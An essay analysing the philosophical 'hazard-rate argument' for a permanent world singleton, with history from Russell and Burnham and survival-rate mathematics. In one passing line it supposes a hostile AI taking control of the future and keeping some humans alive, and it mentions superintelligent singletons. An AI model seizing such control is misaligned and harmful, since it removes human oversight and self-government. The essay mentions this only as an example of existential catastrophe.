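# The hazard-rate argument for a permanent singleton

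## The argument and the ideas behind it

The hazard-rate argument for a permanent singleton is an argument in moral philosophy about how humanity should organise itself over the very long run. It compares two worlds. In one, several independent powers hold weapons that could end civilisation, and every century there is some chance that they use them, or that an accident or a new technology does the same damage. In the other, a single authority controls every dangerous technology, nobody can ever overthrow it, and the chance of catastrophe falls almost to zero. But life under this authority is worse, perhaps less free or less varied, with no prospect of reform. Anyone who wants humanity to last for thousands of centuries seems to have a strong reason to pick the single authority. Philosophers and political theorists have put forward parts of this reasoning since 1945.

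### The basic terms

An *open world* is a world with several independent powers at the top level, whose values and institutions can still change. Its *hazard rate* is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given century, if none has happened in earlier centuries. *Cumulative survival* is the probability that no catastrophe happens before a given date.

This sense of the word *singleton* comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy. It must also have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

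Under this definition, the agency could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart. Bostrom also counted cases with no ruler. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can check who else does, outsiders have a selfish reason to join, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to coordinate action across all of world society, it is a singleton. A singleton would also exist if all advanced cultures independently came to accept the same fundamental values.

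This makes the idea broader than world government. A self-enforcing code could be a singleton without a parliament, and Bostrom imagined a machine that guarantees security and does so little else that people hardly notice it. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. An arms race, for example, could not occur under a singleton because it needs at least two independent competitors.

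*Lock-in* is a separate idea from the singleton, though the two are easily confused. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, uses the term to mean that civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. The state may consist of values, institutions or a distribution of power.

A singleton need not lock in values. In Bostrom's democratic cases, the inhabitants or their elected representatives decide what the singleton aims at, so its aims can change when theirs do. A *permanent* singleton fixes who or what holds supreme power, but values can still change under it over a long history. Not every singleton is permanent, either. Bostrom wrote only that one "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges.

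Values can also lock in without a singleton. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of groups with different values settling space and dividing the star systems among themselves. Targets are hard to hit across light years, and defenders can put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy the resources an attacker wants. Even a group with far fewer resources than its attacker might therefore hold its own system. The first division of space could then last indefinitely, and so could each group's values. The hazard-rate argument concerns the case where a single power stays in control permanently and its worse values persist with it.

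*Extinction* means that humanity dies out and leaves no intelligent successors. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development, so humanity could survive one. Examples would include a permanent global totalitarian regime, or a future in which a hostile artificial intelligence takes control, keeps some humans alive, and produces almost nothing of value. A singleton created to prevent an existential catastrophe could therefore be one itself.

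Bostrom's rule of thumb, *Maxipok*, uses this wider notion. It tells anyone who acts for the impartial good to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without existential catastrophe. Maxipok is the best-known *survival-first rule*, meaning a rule that ranks options by the probability of avoiding catastrophe before it considers how good the surviving future is. *Beyond Existential Risk* also describes a narrower one, Max-PS, which considers only whether human-originating civilisation survives. Max-PS therefore counts a lasting world tyranny as survival, while Maxipok counts it as a catastrophe if the loss is drastic. Under Maxipok, the hazard-rate argument has force only where the singleton is worse than the open world but not disastrously worse.

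### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows. The numbering is a reconstruction, and no writer discussed below set it out in this form.

1. An open world's hazard rate stays well above zero, century after century.
2. A permanent singleton's hazard rate would be close to zero.
3. Over a long future this difference dominates cumulative survival: the open world almost certainly meets with catastrophe, and the singleton probably does not.
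4. Humanity should choose the option with the best cumulative survival.
5. Therefore humanity should accept the permanent singleton, even if its values are worse.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, but the evidence for them is bound to be thin because they concern weapons, politics and technologies that mostly do not exist yet. Premise 1 also has a well-known rival, the *time of perils* hypothesis that risk is high now but will fall to a lasting low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If risk falls in this way without a singleton, premise 1 is false. Jebari and Adler (2025) defend the hypothesis in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*. They expect risk to fall because some form of world governance will emerge and reduce war, arms races and failures of cooperation. This lends some support to premise 2 but does not establish it, because their "world system of governance"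 includes voluntary unions of sovereign states, which are much weaker than an authority that nobody can displace.

Premise 3 follows mathematically from the two before it. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk of extinction or irreversible social collapse this century at about one in six. Jebari and Adler note that if this risk stayed constant, the chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years would reach 84%. Permanence matters as much as safety, because an authority that kept the peace for five centuries and then broke up would return humanity to the old hazard rate, and the five safe centuries would make little difference over thousands of centuries.

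Premise 4 is the moral premise, and it is the only source of the phrase "even if its values are worse" in the conclusion. Someone who accepts the first three premises but ranks options by expected value (the value of each possible future weighted by its probability) would still want to know how much worse the singleton is. Under a survival-first rule, this matters only when two options are equally safe.

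The list leaves out the danger of getting from one world to the other. An attempt to create a singleton might start the war that its founders hoped to prevent. The *transition risk* is the one-off probability that the attempt causes the catastrophe. The list also assumes that the open world and the permanent singleton are the only options. People were already arguing about both gaps in the 1940s.

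### From the atomic bomb to Bostrom

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was writing an article about the bomb three days after the destruction of Hiroshima. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) wrote that "either war or civilization must end". To end war, he argued, an international authority would need the sole power to make atomic weapons, control of all uranium, and enough armed force to protect both. He thought this plan was Utopian because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to pool its arms. So he considered a second plan, in which the United States would use its temporary lead to force disarmament on everyone outside its own alliance, through one or two short wars if necessary. He called this "less desirable, but still preferable to the total obliteration of civilized life". Russell preferred a worse world order here because it was safer, which is the core of premise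 4, though he applied this reasoning to one case and stated no general rule.

Russell was still pressing the point in December 1947, when he told the Royal Empire Society in London that they must establish a world government "in a very few years or we perish", according to a news agency report, NZPA's *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*. The writer and former diplomat Harold Nicolson, who was there, described the speech in *Marginal Comment* (1947). By his account, Russell rejected world government by consent, because the great powers would veto it, and by compulsion, because that would mean a third world war. He proposed instead a federation of the "good" nations, but it would then tell the others to join or face force, so his plan still relied on compulsion. Nicolson worried about who would decide which nations were good, since he saw no tribunal that would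 satisfy everyone.

Scholars disagree about how much war Russell was willing to risk. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, argues that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly favoured a threat of war which he expected to succeed without fighting. On this reading, he judged the transition risk to be low. But by May 1948 he wrote in a private letter that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, and he still endorsed the threat.

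Russell's proposals also differ from a permanent singleton with worse values. As Perkins reads him, the Soviet Union would have lost the right to arm itself and make war but kept its form of government, including socialism. The guardian Russell described in a talk of November 1948 was also temporary, however long it might last. He wanted the Western alliance to remain uniquely powerful "until the world has been educated into a unified sanity".

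James Burnham, an American political theorist, put the choice more starkly in *The Struggle for the World* (1947). He reasoned that if two powers have atomic weapons, each leader knows that the other could destroy him at any moment and that the other has the same fear of him. Neither can rely on the other's goodwill, so each has reason to strike first. Burnham concluded that civilisation could survive only under an absolute monopoly of atomic weapons.

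Burnham thought a world government with free and equal members would be the best monopolist, but he did not believe one could form in time. The Greek city-states had failed to unite even though they shared a culture and faced conquest by Macedonia and then Rome. The remaining option was a "World Empire", a state dominant over the whole world, set up at least partly by force or the threat of it, in which one group of peoples holds more than its equal share of power. Its one essential task would be to keep the monopoly, and in other matters it could leave its subjects a good deal of freedom. He admitted that it might start as a totalitarian tyranny or become one, but he denied that this was inevitable.

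Jebari and Adler place Burnham among the "nuclear one-worlders", international relations theorists who thought atomic weapons had made a world state probable or even desirable. Reviewers objected that the choice he presented was too narrow. The Spectator's reviewer, in *Marxism and the Atom* (1948), advised suspicion of "only alternatives" because so many factors were involved. The objection is at least as strong against a choice that is supposed to hold for thousands of centuries.

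Burnham would have rejected such a timescale. He wrote that political action makes sense over "decades or a generation" and not over centuries. He expected the decisive war within a few decades at most, so his argument does not depend on a small risk accumulating over time. His main fear was also for Western civilisation; he thought the annihilation of all human life possible but improbable.

Bostrom took a longer view, treating war between great powers as one of several coordination problems, along with a wasteful race to colonise space and evolutionary pressures that might lead to a dystopia if no agency could redirect them. He also thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His Maxipok rule gives avoiding catastrophe priority over other goals. The hazard-rate argument takes most of its ideas from the singleton and Maxipok.

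### Who accepts the argument

None of these writers asserts all five steps. Bostrom held that singletons can be good, bad or neutral, and he warned that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. According to a hostile review of Burnham's book by the Trotskyist writer Joseph Hansen (1947), Burnham rejected a Soviet monopoly of atomic weapons although it too would prevent atomic destruction. In 1950, as Perkins records, Russell still held that war was preferable to the extension of the Kremlin's power over the whole world, so he rejected step 5 for that particular singleton. By the late 1950s, according to *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, an article in the journal of Russell studies, he had reversed this ranking and preferred submission over nuclear war, while campaigning for disarmament as a way to avoid both.

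Recent authors mostly treat the trade-off as a problem to examine. Jebari and Adler argue that world governance would make extinction less likely, but they do not ask anyone to accept worse values in exchange. *Singleton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents it as an open research question whether the fall in other existential risks would outweigh the risk that a world government becomes a permanent tyranny. The post sets a modest standard for an acceptable singleton, which need only be as good as a developed democracy today. Readers who would oppose any world government without some favourite safeguard are asked whether life in the democracies that lack it is so intolerable that they would rather see humanity go extinct.

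*Beyond Existential Risk* contains the closest match to the full argument, a test case in which a strong world government removes a small risk of extinction but makes the whole future somewhat worse. Maxipok implies that we should choose this government, and the paper presents that as a reason to reject Maxipok.

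## How a risk per century adds up over a long future

If the hazard rate is r in every century, the chance of surviving any one century is 1 − r. To survive two centuries, humanity has to survive the first and then the second, so its chance is (1 − r) × (1 − r). Each further century multiplies the chance by 1 − r again:

cumulative survival over N centuries = (1 − r)^N

The chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is 1 − (1 − r)^N. Ord's one in six becomes 84% over ten centuries because the chance of surviving all ten is (5/6)^10, or about 16%. The table gives cumulative survival at several constant hazard rates, calculated as (1 − r)^N.

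| Hazard rate per century | 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries | 10,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16% | 0.000001% | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

A hazard rate of 1% per century looks tolerable over a thousand years, but over 100,000 years it leaves humanity about one chance in 23,000 of survival. At low hazard rates, cutting the rate tenfold lets humanity last about ten times as long with the same chance of survival.

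The formula also gives the expected number of further centuries, which is the chance of surviving at least one century, plus the chance of surviving at least two, and so on without end. The sum is (1 − r)/r, or five centuries at a risk of one in six, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. The actual number could fall far from these averages. At 1%, there is about an even chance of catastrophe within 69 centuries.

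A small change in cumulative survival can require an enormous change in the hazard rate. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, and argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this claim concerns cumulative risk. After such a cut, humanity's chance of lasting the billion years would have to be at least one in 100 million. Over ten million centuries, that requires a hazard rate below about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, slightly lower than the formula gives.) Many of the writers he discusses put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher.

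Thorstad concludes that long-run survival is a coordination problem between generations. If the aim is an average hazard rate of one in a million and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to make up for it. No generation can do much to monitor or punish later ones, so each has an incentive to take risks whose harm falls mostly on others. A permanent singleton would be one way to bind generations to an agreement to limit risk. Thorstad leaves open whether there are ethical limits on how people who had no voice in the agreement may be bound to it.

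### Surviving without end

If the hazard rate r stays constant and above zero, (1 − r)^N shrinks towards zero as N grows, so catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, makes this point about anything that can be lost permanently, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation. He notes that a thing must become safer over time to have any chance of lasting forever.

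Suppose the hazard rate differs from century to century: r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. Cumulative survival is the product (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)… For small hazards, 1 − r is very close to e^(−r), so the product is close to e raised to minus the sum of all the hazards. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of surviving forever is zero, so the hazard must fall fast enough to keep the sum finite. If the sum is finite, and no single century brings certain catastrophe, the chance is above zero. Statisticians use the same condition in medicine. They call the share of cases in which the failure never comes the "cure fraction" (*Is there a cap on longevity?*, a 2021 review of the statistics of human lifespan).

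A hazard rate that falls towards zero may still fall too slowly to leave any chance of surviving forever. Suppose the risk is one in six this century, one in seven in the next, one in eight in the one after, and so on. The chance of surviving N centuries is then 5/(N + 5), which is 4.8% after 100 centuries, 0.5% after 1,000, and approaches zero as N grows.

Eubanks gives an example of a hazard that falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving forever. Suppose something survives the first period with probability p, the second with probability p^b, the third with probability p^(b²), and so on, where b is less than one. Its chance of surviving forever is then p^(1/(1 − b)). If b is 0.6, the risk over an infinite future equals the risk of two and a half periods at the starting level. A civilisation that started with a one in six risk of catastrophe per period and improved at this rate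 would have a 63% chance of never suffering one.

In the hazard-rate argument, "close to zero" can therefore mean either that the hazard rate falls fast enough for its sum over time to be finite, or that it is constant but low enough for some stated horizon. A singleton with a constant hazard rate of one in 100,000 per century would have a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries, but only a 0.005% chance of lasting a million centuries. To have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries, it needs a hazard rate of about one in 9,500 per century. To have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, it needs a rate of about one in 95 million per century.

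Natural disasters may set a minimum for the rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that the chance of supervolcanoes, asteroids and other natural disasters ending humanity is below one in 870,000 per year, or roughly one in 8,700 per century. The true rate could be much lower, but at this upper bound, a singleton that removed every man-made danger and no natural ones would have about a 32% chance of lasting a million years.

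A ban on dangerous new technology would not be enough either. In the model that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, the hazard rate depends on the level of technology. If technology stops advancing at a level where the hazard rate is above zero, the rate stays there and a catastrophe eventually happens. They imagine a return to the world of 1924. That world was perhaps safer than today's, but its people would probably go on to repeat the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century, and after enough repeats one would end in catastrophe. A singleton that froze technology would face the same problem unless it kept finding ways to make existing technology safer.

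Redundancy can lower the hazard, within limits. Eubanks imagines data stored on drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in a year. The owner adds one drive every year and replaces the ones that fail. If the failures are independent, the data has a 29% chance of lasting forever. But with any constant yearly chance of an event that destroys all the drives at once, that chance falls to zero. Eubanks therefore distinguishes survival by making many varied copies from survival by a single system that has to predict every fatal threat. He puts a civilisation in the second group.

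### What a reduction in risk is worth

The chance of survival alone does not give the value of making the world safer. *High risk, low reward*, another paper by Thorstad, works this out with what he calls the Simple Model, which an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. The model assumes that every century has the same value v, that the hazard rate r is constant, and that every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. The expected value of the future is then the value of one century multiplied by the expected number of further centuries:

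V = v(1 − r)/r

At a hazard rate of 20% the future is worth 4v, the value of only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Suppose someone removes all the risk from the present century and changes nothing afterwards. At 20%, humanity is certain to get one more century, worth v, and then faces the old odds, worth another 4v, so the total rises from 4v to 5v. At 1%, it rises from 99v to 100v. The gain is one century in both cases, and cutting the risk by a fraction f gains f times v. In this model, reducing the present century's risk alone can't be worth more than one additional century. Making N centuries perfectly safe adds N centuries of value at any hazard rate, so a singleton that lasted only five centuries would add 5v.

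High risk can lower these figures but does not raise them. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the hazard rate is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%, because a saved world is worth less if it will probably be destroyed soon afterwards. The main lesson of *High risk, low reward* is that the more dangerous the future looks, the less there is to gain by getting through the next part of it.

The result holds up fairly well if later centuries are better than earlier ones. If a century's value grows in proportion to its distance from the present, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v at a hazard rate of 20% and 50v at 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the distance, the figures are 4.5v and 49,950v. Growth makes survival much more valuable, but mostly in worlds that are already fairly safe.

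The dangers an intervention does not address limit its value in a similar way. Thorstad shows this with a published estimate of what it would cost to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% for the next million years. The estimate assumed that humanity would otherwise survive the million years, and on its most favourable assumptions it came to about 12 cents per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a total hazard rate of 20% from all causes, the cost rose to $50. The same reasoning applies to a singleton that abolishes war. If the hazard rate is 20% and war accounts for three-quarters of it, ending war leaves 5%, and the expected future grows from four centuries to 19, which is a large improvement but far short of thousands of centuries.

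The picture changes when an intervention reduces risk in every century. A cut by a fraction f in all centuries at once is worth

(f/(1 − f)) × (v/r)

At a hazard rate of 20% per century, a 10% cut in the risk is worth five-ninths of a century and a 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. By the same formula, a 99% cut is worth 495 centuries and a 99.99% cut almost 50,000. Nearly all of the benefit comes from removing the last traces of risk. As the cut approaches 100%, its value grows without limit, so eliminating the risk entirely would have infinite value.

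Thorstad mentions this last result in a footnote and adds that he knows of no proposed intervention that could achieve it. He also doubts that institutions founded today would stand, or have successors, millions of years from now. A permanent singleton is a candidate for such an intervention, since it would by definition last that long. The strong world government imagined in Forethought's *Against Maxipok* is a weaker candidate, since it only lowers the risk. In another footnote, Thorstad considers whether artificial intelligence might put civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, but he leaves the question aside as too large for the paper.

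Infinite value is hard to use in an argument. Thorstad points out that humanity may be able to reach only a finite amount of space, that tiny chances of infinite gain could dominate every decision, and that philosophers have not settled how to reason about infinities. Infinite value also creates a problem for the hazard-rate argument. If a perfectly safe future has infinite value, so does one in which every century is half as good, and the loss of value that made the singleton questionable no longer affects the total. A finite horizon avoids this because the total is then finite, at most 1,000v over 1,000 centuries, and depends on how good each century is.

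### If the danger is temporary

The Simple Model keeps the hazard rate constant, which the time of perils hypothesis denies. Thorstad models that hypothesis by letting the rate stay at r for N centuries and then drop to a lower rate, s. The value of the future is now an average of two Simple Models:

V = [1 − (1 − r)^N] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × v(1 − s)/s

The expression (1 − r)^N is the chance of getting through the dangerous period. If that chance is good and s is very small, the last term is huge. Cutting this century's risk is then valuable because it helps humanity to reach the safe period. With r at 20%, the paper gives these values for a 10% cut in this century's risk:

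| Hazard rate after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Under the Simple Model, the same cut is worth 0.1v. It is still worth 0.1v if the danger lasts 50 centuries, however safe the world becomes later, because almost no civilisation would survive that long. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to devote a great deal to surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they would do better to enjoy the time they have left. Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so soon and so far.

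The same formula applies to a singleton that takes N centuries to establish. With a hazard rate of 20% per century until then and 0.01% afterwards, a singleton established after two centuries gives an expected future of about 6,400 centuries. If it takes 50 centuries, the expected future is only about 4.1 centuries, barely more than with no singleton. Humanity has a 64% chance of surviving until the earlier singleton and about one chance in 70,000 of surviving until the later one. Hurrying has a downside if it raises the transition risk.

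### If nobody knows the hazard rate

All of these calculations assume a known hazard rate, but nobody knows the real one. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post criticizing Thorstad's work, calculates that this rate gives about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The post considers the first figure plausible and the second much too low, and argues that a constant rate suits only someone who is sure what the rate is.

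Someone who is unsure of the hazard rate should calculate cumulative survival under each possible rate and average the results, weighted by how likely each rate is. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* reports this rule from work by Sozou on how animals and people should value rewards that they might lose while waiting. Averaging the hazard rates first and applying the formula once gives a very different answer.

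Take an invented example. Someone has 90% credence that the open world's hazard rate is 1%, and 10% credence that it is 0.001%. The average of the two rates is about 0.9%, which would give a 0.012% chance of surviving 1,000 centuries. The correct calculation is

0.9 × 0.99^1000 + 0.1 × 0.99999^1000 ≈ 0.099

or about 9.9%, more than 800 times as high. The difference grows with time:

| Centuries | Survival, using the average rate | Survival, calculated correctly | Credence in the 0.001% rate, given survival |
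|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.5% | 42.9% | 23% |
| 500 | 1.1% | 10.5% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.012% | 9.9% | 99.96% |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | 9.0% | effectively 100% |

The last column shows the reason for the result. If the dangerous hypothesis is true, humanity will almost certainly be gone within 1,000 centuries. If humanity survives that long, the safe hypothesis is almost certainly true, and the next century's risk is close to 0.001%. So the expected hazard rate falls over time, even though the rate is constant under each hypothesis. The climate economist Martin Weitzman made the equivalent point about discount rates in "Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate" (title as given in a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*).

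The safe hypothesis dominates expected value even more strongly. In the Simple Model, the expected future in this example is about 10,000 centuries, and more than 99% of that comes from the safe hypothesis, which has only 10% credence. Using the average rate instead would give about 110 centuries.

Even with uncertainty about the hazard rate, the chance of survival in the example approaches zero, eventually at the slow pace of the safer rate. It levels off above zero only for someone who gives some credence to a future in which the sum of the hazards is finite.

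This weakens premise 3 of the hazard-rate argument, the claim that the open world will almost certainly suffer a catastrophe. Someone certain that the open world's hazard rate is 1% per century would expect a perfectly safe singleton to make humanity about 23,000 times as likely to survive 1,000 centuries. Someone with 10% credence that the open world is lastingly safe would expect the singleton to make survival only about ten times as likely. Whether that gain is worth it depends on how much worse life would be under the singleton.

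The same calculation applies to doubts about the singleton. If its hazard rate is 0.001% with 90% credence and 1% with 10% credence, its chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is 89%. Both results are close to the credence that each world is safe, which is 10% for the open world and 90% for the singleton. Over this horizon, hazard rates of 1% and 5% both make catastrophe almost certain, so the comparison depends mainly on how likely each world is to be safe.

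## Comparing an open world with a permanent singleton

The choice between the two worlds depends on how much longer humanity would last under the singleton and how much worse each century would be. Thorstad's Simple Model can account for both factors. He used it to value reductions in risk within a single world. Applying his formula to each world gives a comparison that he did not make.

### The two-world model

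Suppose the open world has a hazard rate of h in every century, and each century that humanity survives there is worth v. Under the Simple Model, the open world's expected value is v(1 − h)/h.

The singleton needs three more numbers. Its own hazard rate is s. Its *relative value*, q, is the value of a century under the singleton divided by the value of a century in the surviving open world, so q = 0.95 means that life is 5% worse. The third number is the transition risk, k. If the attempt happens at once, humanity has a 1 − k chance of reaching the singleton, and the expected value of trying is

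(1 − k) × qv × (1 − s)/s

The two expected values are equal when q is at its *break-even value*:

break-even value = [(1 − h)/h] ÷ [(1 − k)(1 − s)/s]

The value of a century, v, cancels out. Anyone who maximises expected value should choose the singleton if q is above this figure and the open world if it is below.

An open world with a hazard rate of 1% per century can expect 99 more centuries. That rate is about a tenth of the Stern Review's figure, which *Extinction risk and longtermism* reports the economist Yew-Kwang Ng considers at least ten times too high. A singleton with a hazard rate of 0.1% can expect 999 more centuries. If there is no transition risk, the break-even value is 99/999, or about 0.10, so the singleton is the better choice even if life under it is worth only an eighth as much as life in the open world. If the singleton's hazard rate is 0.01%, the break-even value is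 about 0.01.

| Open world's hazard (h) | Singleton's hazard (s) | k = 0 | k = 10% | k = 50% | k = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

When both hazards are small, the break-even value without transition risk is close to s/h, so a singleton that is ten times as safe can be nearly ten times worse per century and still break even. In the last row, the open world is already fairly safe and the singleton only halves the remaining risk. If the chance of disaster at the founding is 50%, that singleton has to be as good as the open world to break even, and if the chance is 90%, it has to be five times better.

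In the other rows, expected value favours the attempt even when the transition risk is surprisingly high. With h at 1%, s at 0.1% and q at 0.95, it does so as long as the chance that the attempt destroys humanity is below about 90%. If only cumulative survival counts, the highest acceptable risk can be lower or higher than this, depending on the horizon. It is 8.6% over ten centuries and 60% over 100 centuries. Over 1,000 centuries it rises to 99.99%, because the open world has almost no chance of lasting that long anyway. Few people would accept such a gamble, and the reason to hesitate is that these figures treat h as known and permanent.

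They also assume that q stays the same in every century. If later centuries are better than earlier ones in both worlds, safety matters even more. *High risk, low reward* gives the formula v(1 − r)/r², where r is the hazard rate, for a world whose centuries grow in value in proportion to their distance from the present. Using it for both worlds lowers the break-even value in the second row of the table, without transition risk, from 0.10 to 0.01. But a singleton might stop this growth. If it did while the open world kept improving, the break-even value would rise to 9.9, meaning the singleton would have to start out about ten times better than the open world to make up for the lost growth.

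### The Strong World Government case

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, tests Maxipok on a case with much smaller numbers. In this case, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control over citizens, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Forethought's summary of the paper describes this as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse", but Maxipok still implies that they should form the world government, because this lowers the risk of extinction.

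To show what Maxipok leaves out, MacAskill and Assadi split the value of any action into two parts. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe under a baseline in which nobody acts, and P₁ the chance if somebody does. Let K₀ and K₁ be the expected value of the future in each case, given that no existential catastrophe happens. The action's overall impact is then

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

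The first term, the *existential impact*, comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second, the *trajectory impact*, comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

If we ignore other dangers, P₀ is 0.99 and P₁ is 1 in the world government case. If a surviving future under the baseline is worth 1, one under the world government is worth 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The world government makes the future worse by 0.04, since it replaces a 99% chance of a future worth 1 with a certain future worth 0.95.

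Maxipok includes only the first term. A 5% loss is not drastic, so life under the world government still counts as an "OK outcome", and Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike. Expected value also includes the second term, which here is five times larger than the first and has the opposite sign.

MacAskill and Assadi also give a more exact version of Maxipok, which holds that in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action with near-best overall impact also has close to near-best existential impact. They suggest, for example, that "near-best" could mean 90% of the maximum and "close to near-best" 88%. The world government case is a counterexample to this version too, because the best choice overall is to do nothing, which achieves none of the possible existential impact.

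The result depends on the sizes of the risk and the loss. The world government would be worth having if it reduced future value by less than 1%, or if the risk it removed were greater than 5%. If it could remove all of Ord's one-in-six risk while still reducing future value by 5%, its existential impact would be +0.167 and its trajectory impact −0.05, so it would be the better choice under both Maxipok and expected value.

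Maxipok and expected value would also agree if every possible future were either very good or almost worthless, because there would be no 5% loss to weigh against survival. MacAskill and Assadi accept that focusing only on existential risk would then make sense, but they doubt that futures divide this sharply.

### When the danger returns every century

The case compares a risk in one century with a loss in every century. That is a natural way to test Maxipok, but it leaves out the recurring risk that is central to the hazard-rate argument. If small groups can still make the weapons in later centuries, the open world faces the 1% risk again in each of them.

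Suppose it does, while the world government keeps the risk at zero. Each surviving century is worth 1 in the open world and 0.95 under the world government. The expected totals are:

| Centuries | Open world | World government |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 4.85 | 4.75 |
| 9 | 8.56 | 8.55 |
| 10 | 9.47 | 9.50 |
| 100 | 62.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 950 |

The open world is still slightly ahead after nine centuries. From the tenth onwards the world government is ahead, and over 1,000 centuries it is worth nearly ten times as much.

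The split into two kinds of impact explains the reversal. The trajectory impact is −0.05 in every century. The existential impact on a given century is the chance that the open world would already have ended by then, which is 0.01 in the first century, 0.049 in the fifth and 0.059 in the sixth. So the world government does better in each century from the sixth onwards, and by the tenth it has made up for its losses in the first five. Over 1,000 centuries the existential impact adds up to +901 and the trajectory impact to −50.

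A persistent hazard can therefore give the singleton the higher expected value, even without a rule that puts survival first. The singleton need not be perfectly safe. In a future without a fixed end, a permanent 5% loss of value is worth accepting if the hazard falls from 1% per century to anything below about 0.95%.

This holds only if bioterrorism is the main danger. Suppose both worlds also face a 20% risk per century from other causes that the world government cannot reduce. The open world's expected future is then worth 3.81 centuries and the world government's 3.80, so the open world is marginally better again. When other dangers will probably end humanity soon, removing a 1% risk per century adds too little time to make up for a loss that begins immediately. The two worlds are equally good when the risk from other causes is about 19% per century, which is within the range of the pessimistic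 estimates that Thorstad discusses.

The result also depends on how long the hazard lasts. If the 1% risk recurs each century for five centuries and then disappears for good, the open world has a 95.1% chance of reaching safety. Over a very long future, that is worth slightly more than the certain 0.95 under the world government. If the risk lasts six centuries, the chance falls to 94.1%, and the world government is better.

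### If the open world might become safe by itself

Nobody knows how long the open world's hazard would last, or whether it would ever end, but over a very long future the comparison doesn't require knowing this. Let a be the chance that the open world reaches lasting safety by itself, and b the chance that trying to build a singleton leads to lasting safety. The value of b accounts for the transition risk and the chance that the singleton turns out to be unsafe or falls apart.

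The reasoning comes from the time of perils model in *High risk, low reward*, which weights the value of a safe world by the chance of getting there. If a safe future is long enough, almost all the expected value lies in it. Call the value of a safe open future 1. The open world is then worth about a, and the singleton project about b × q. So:

- a survival-first rule chooses the singleton when b is greater than a
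- expected value chooses the singleton when bq is greater than a, which means that q must be greater than a/b

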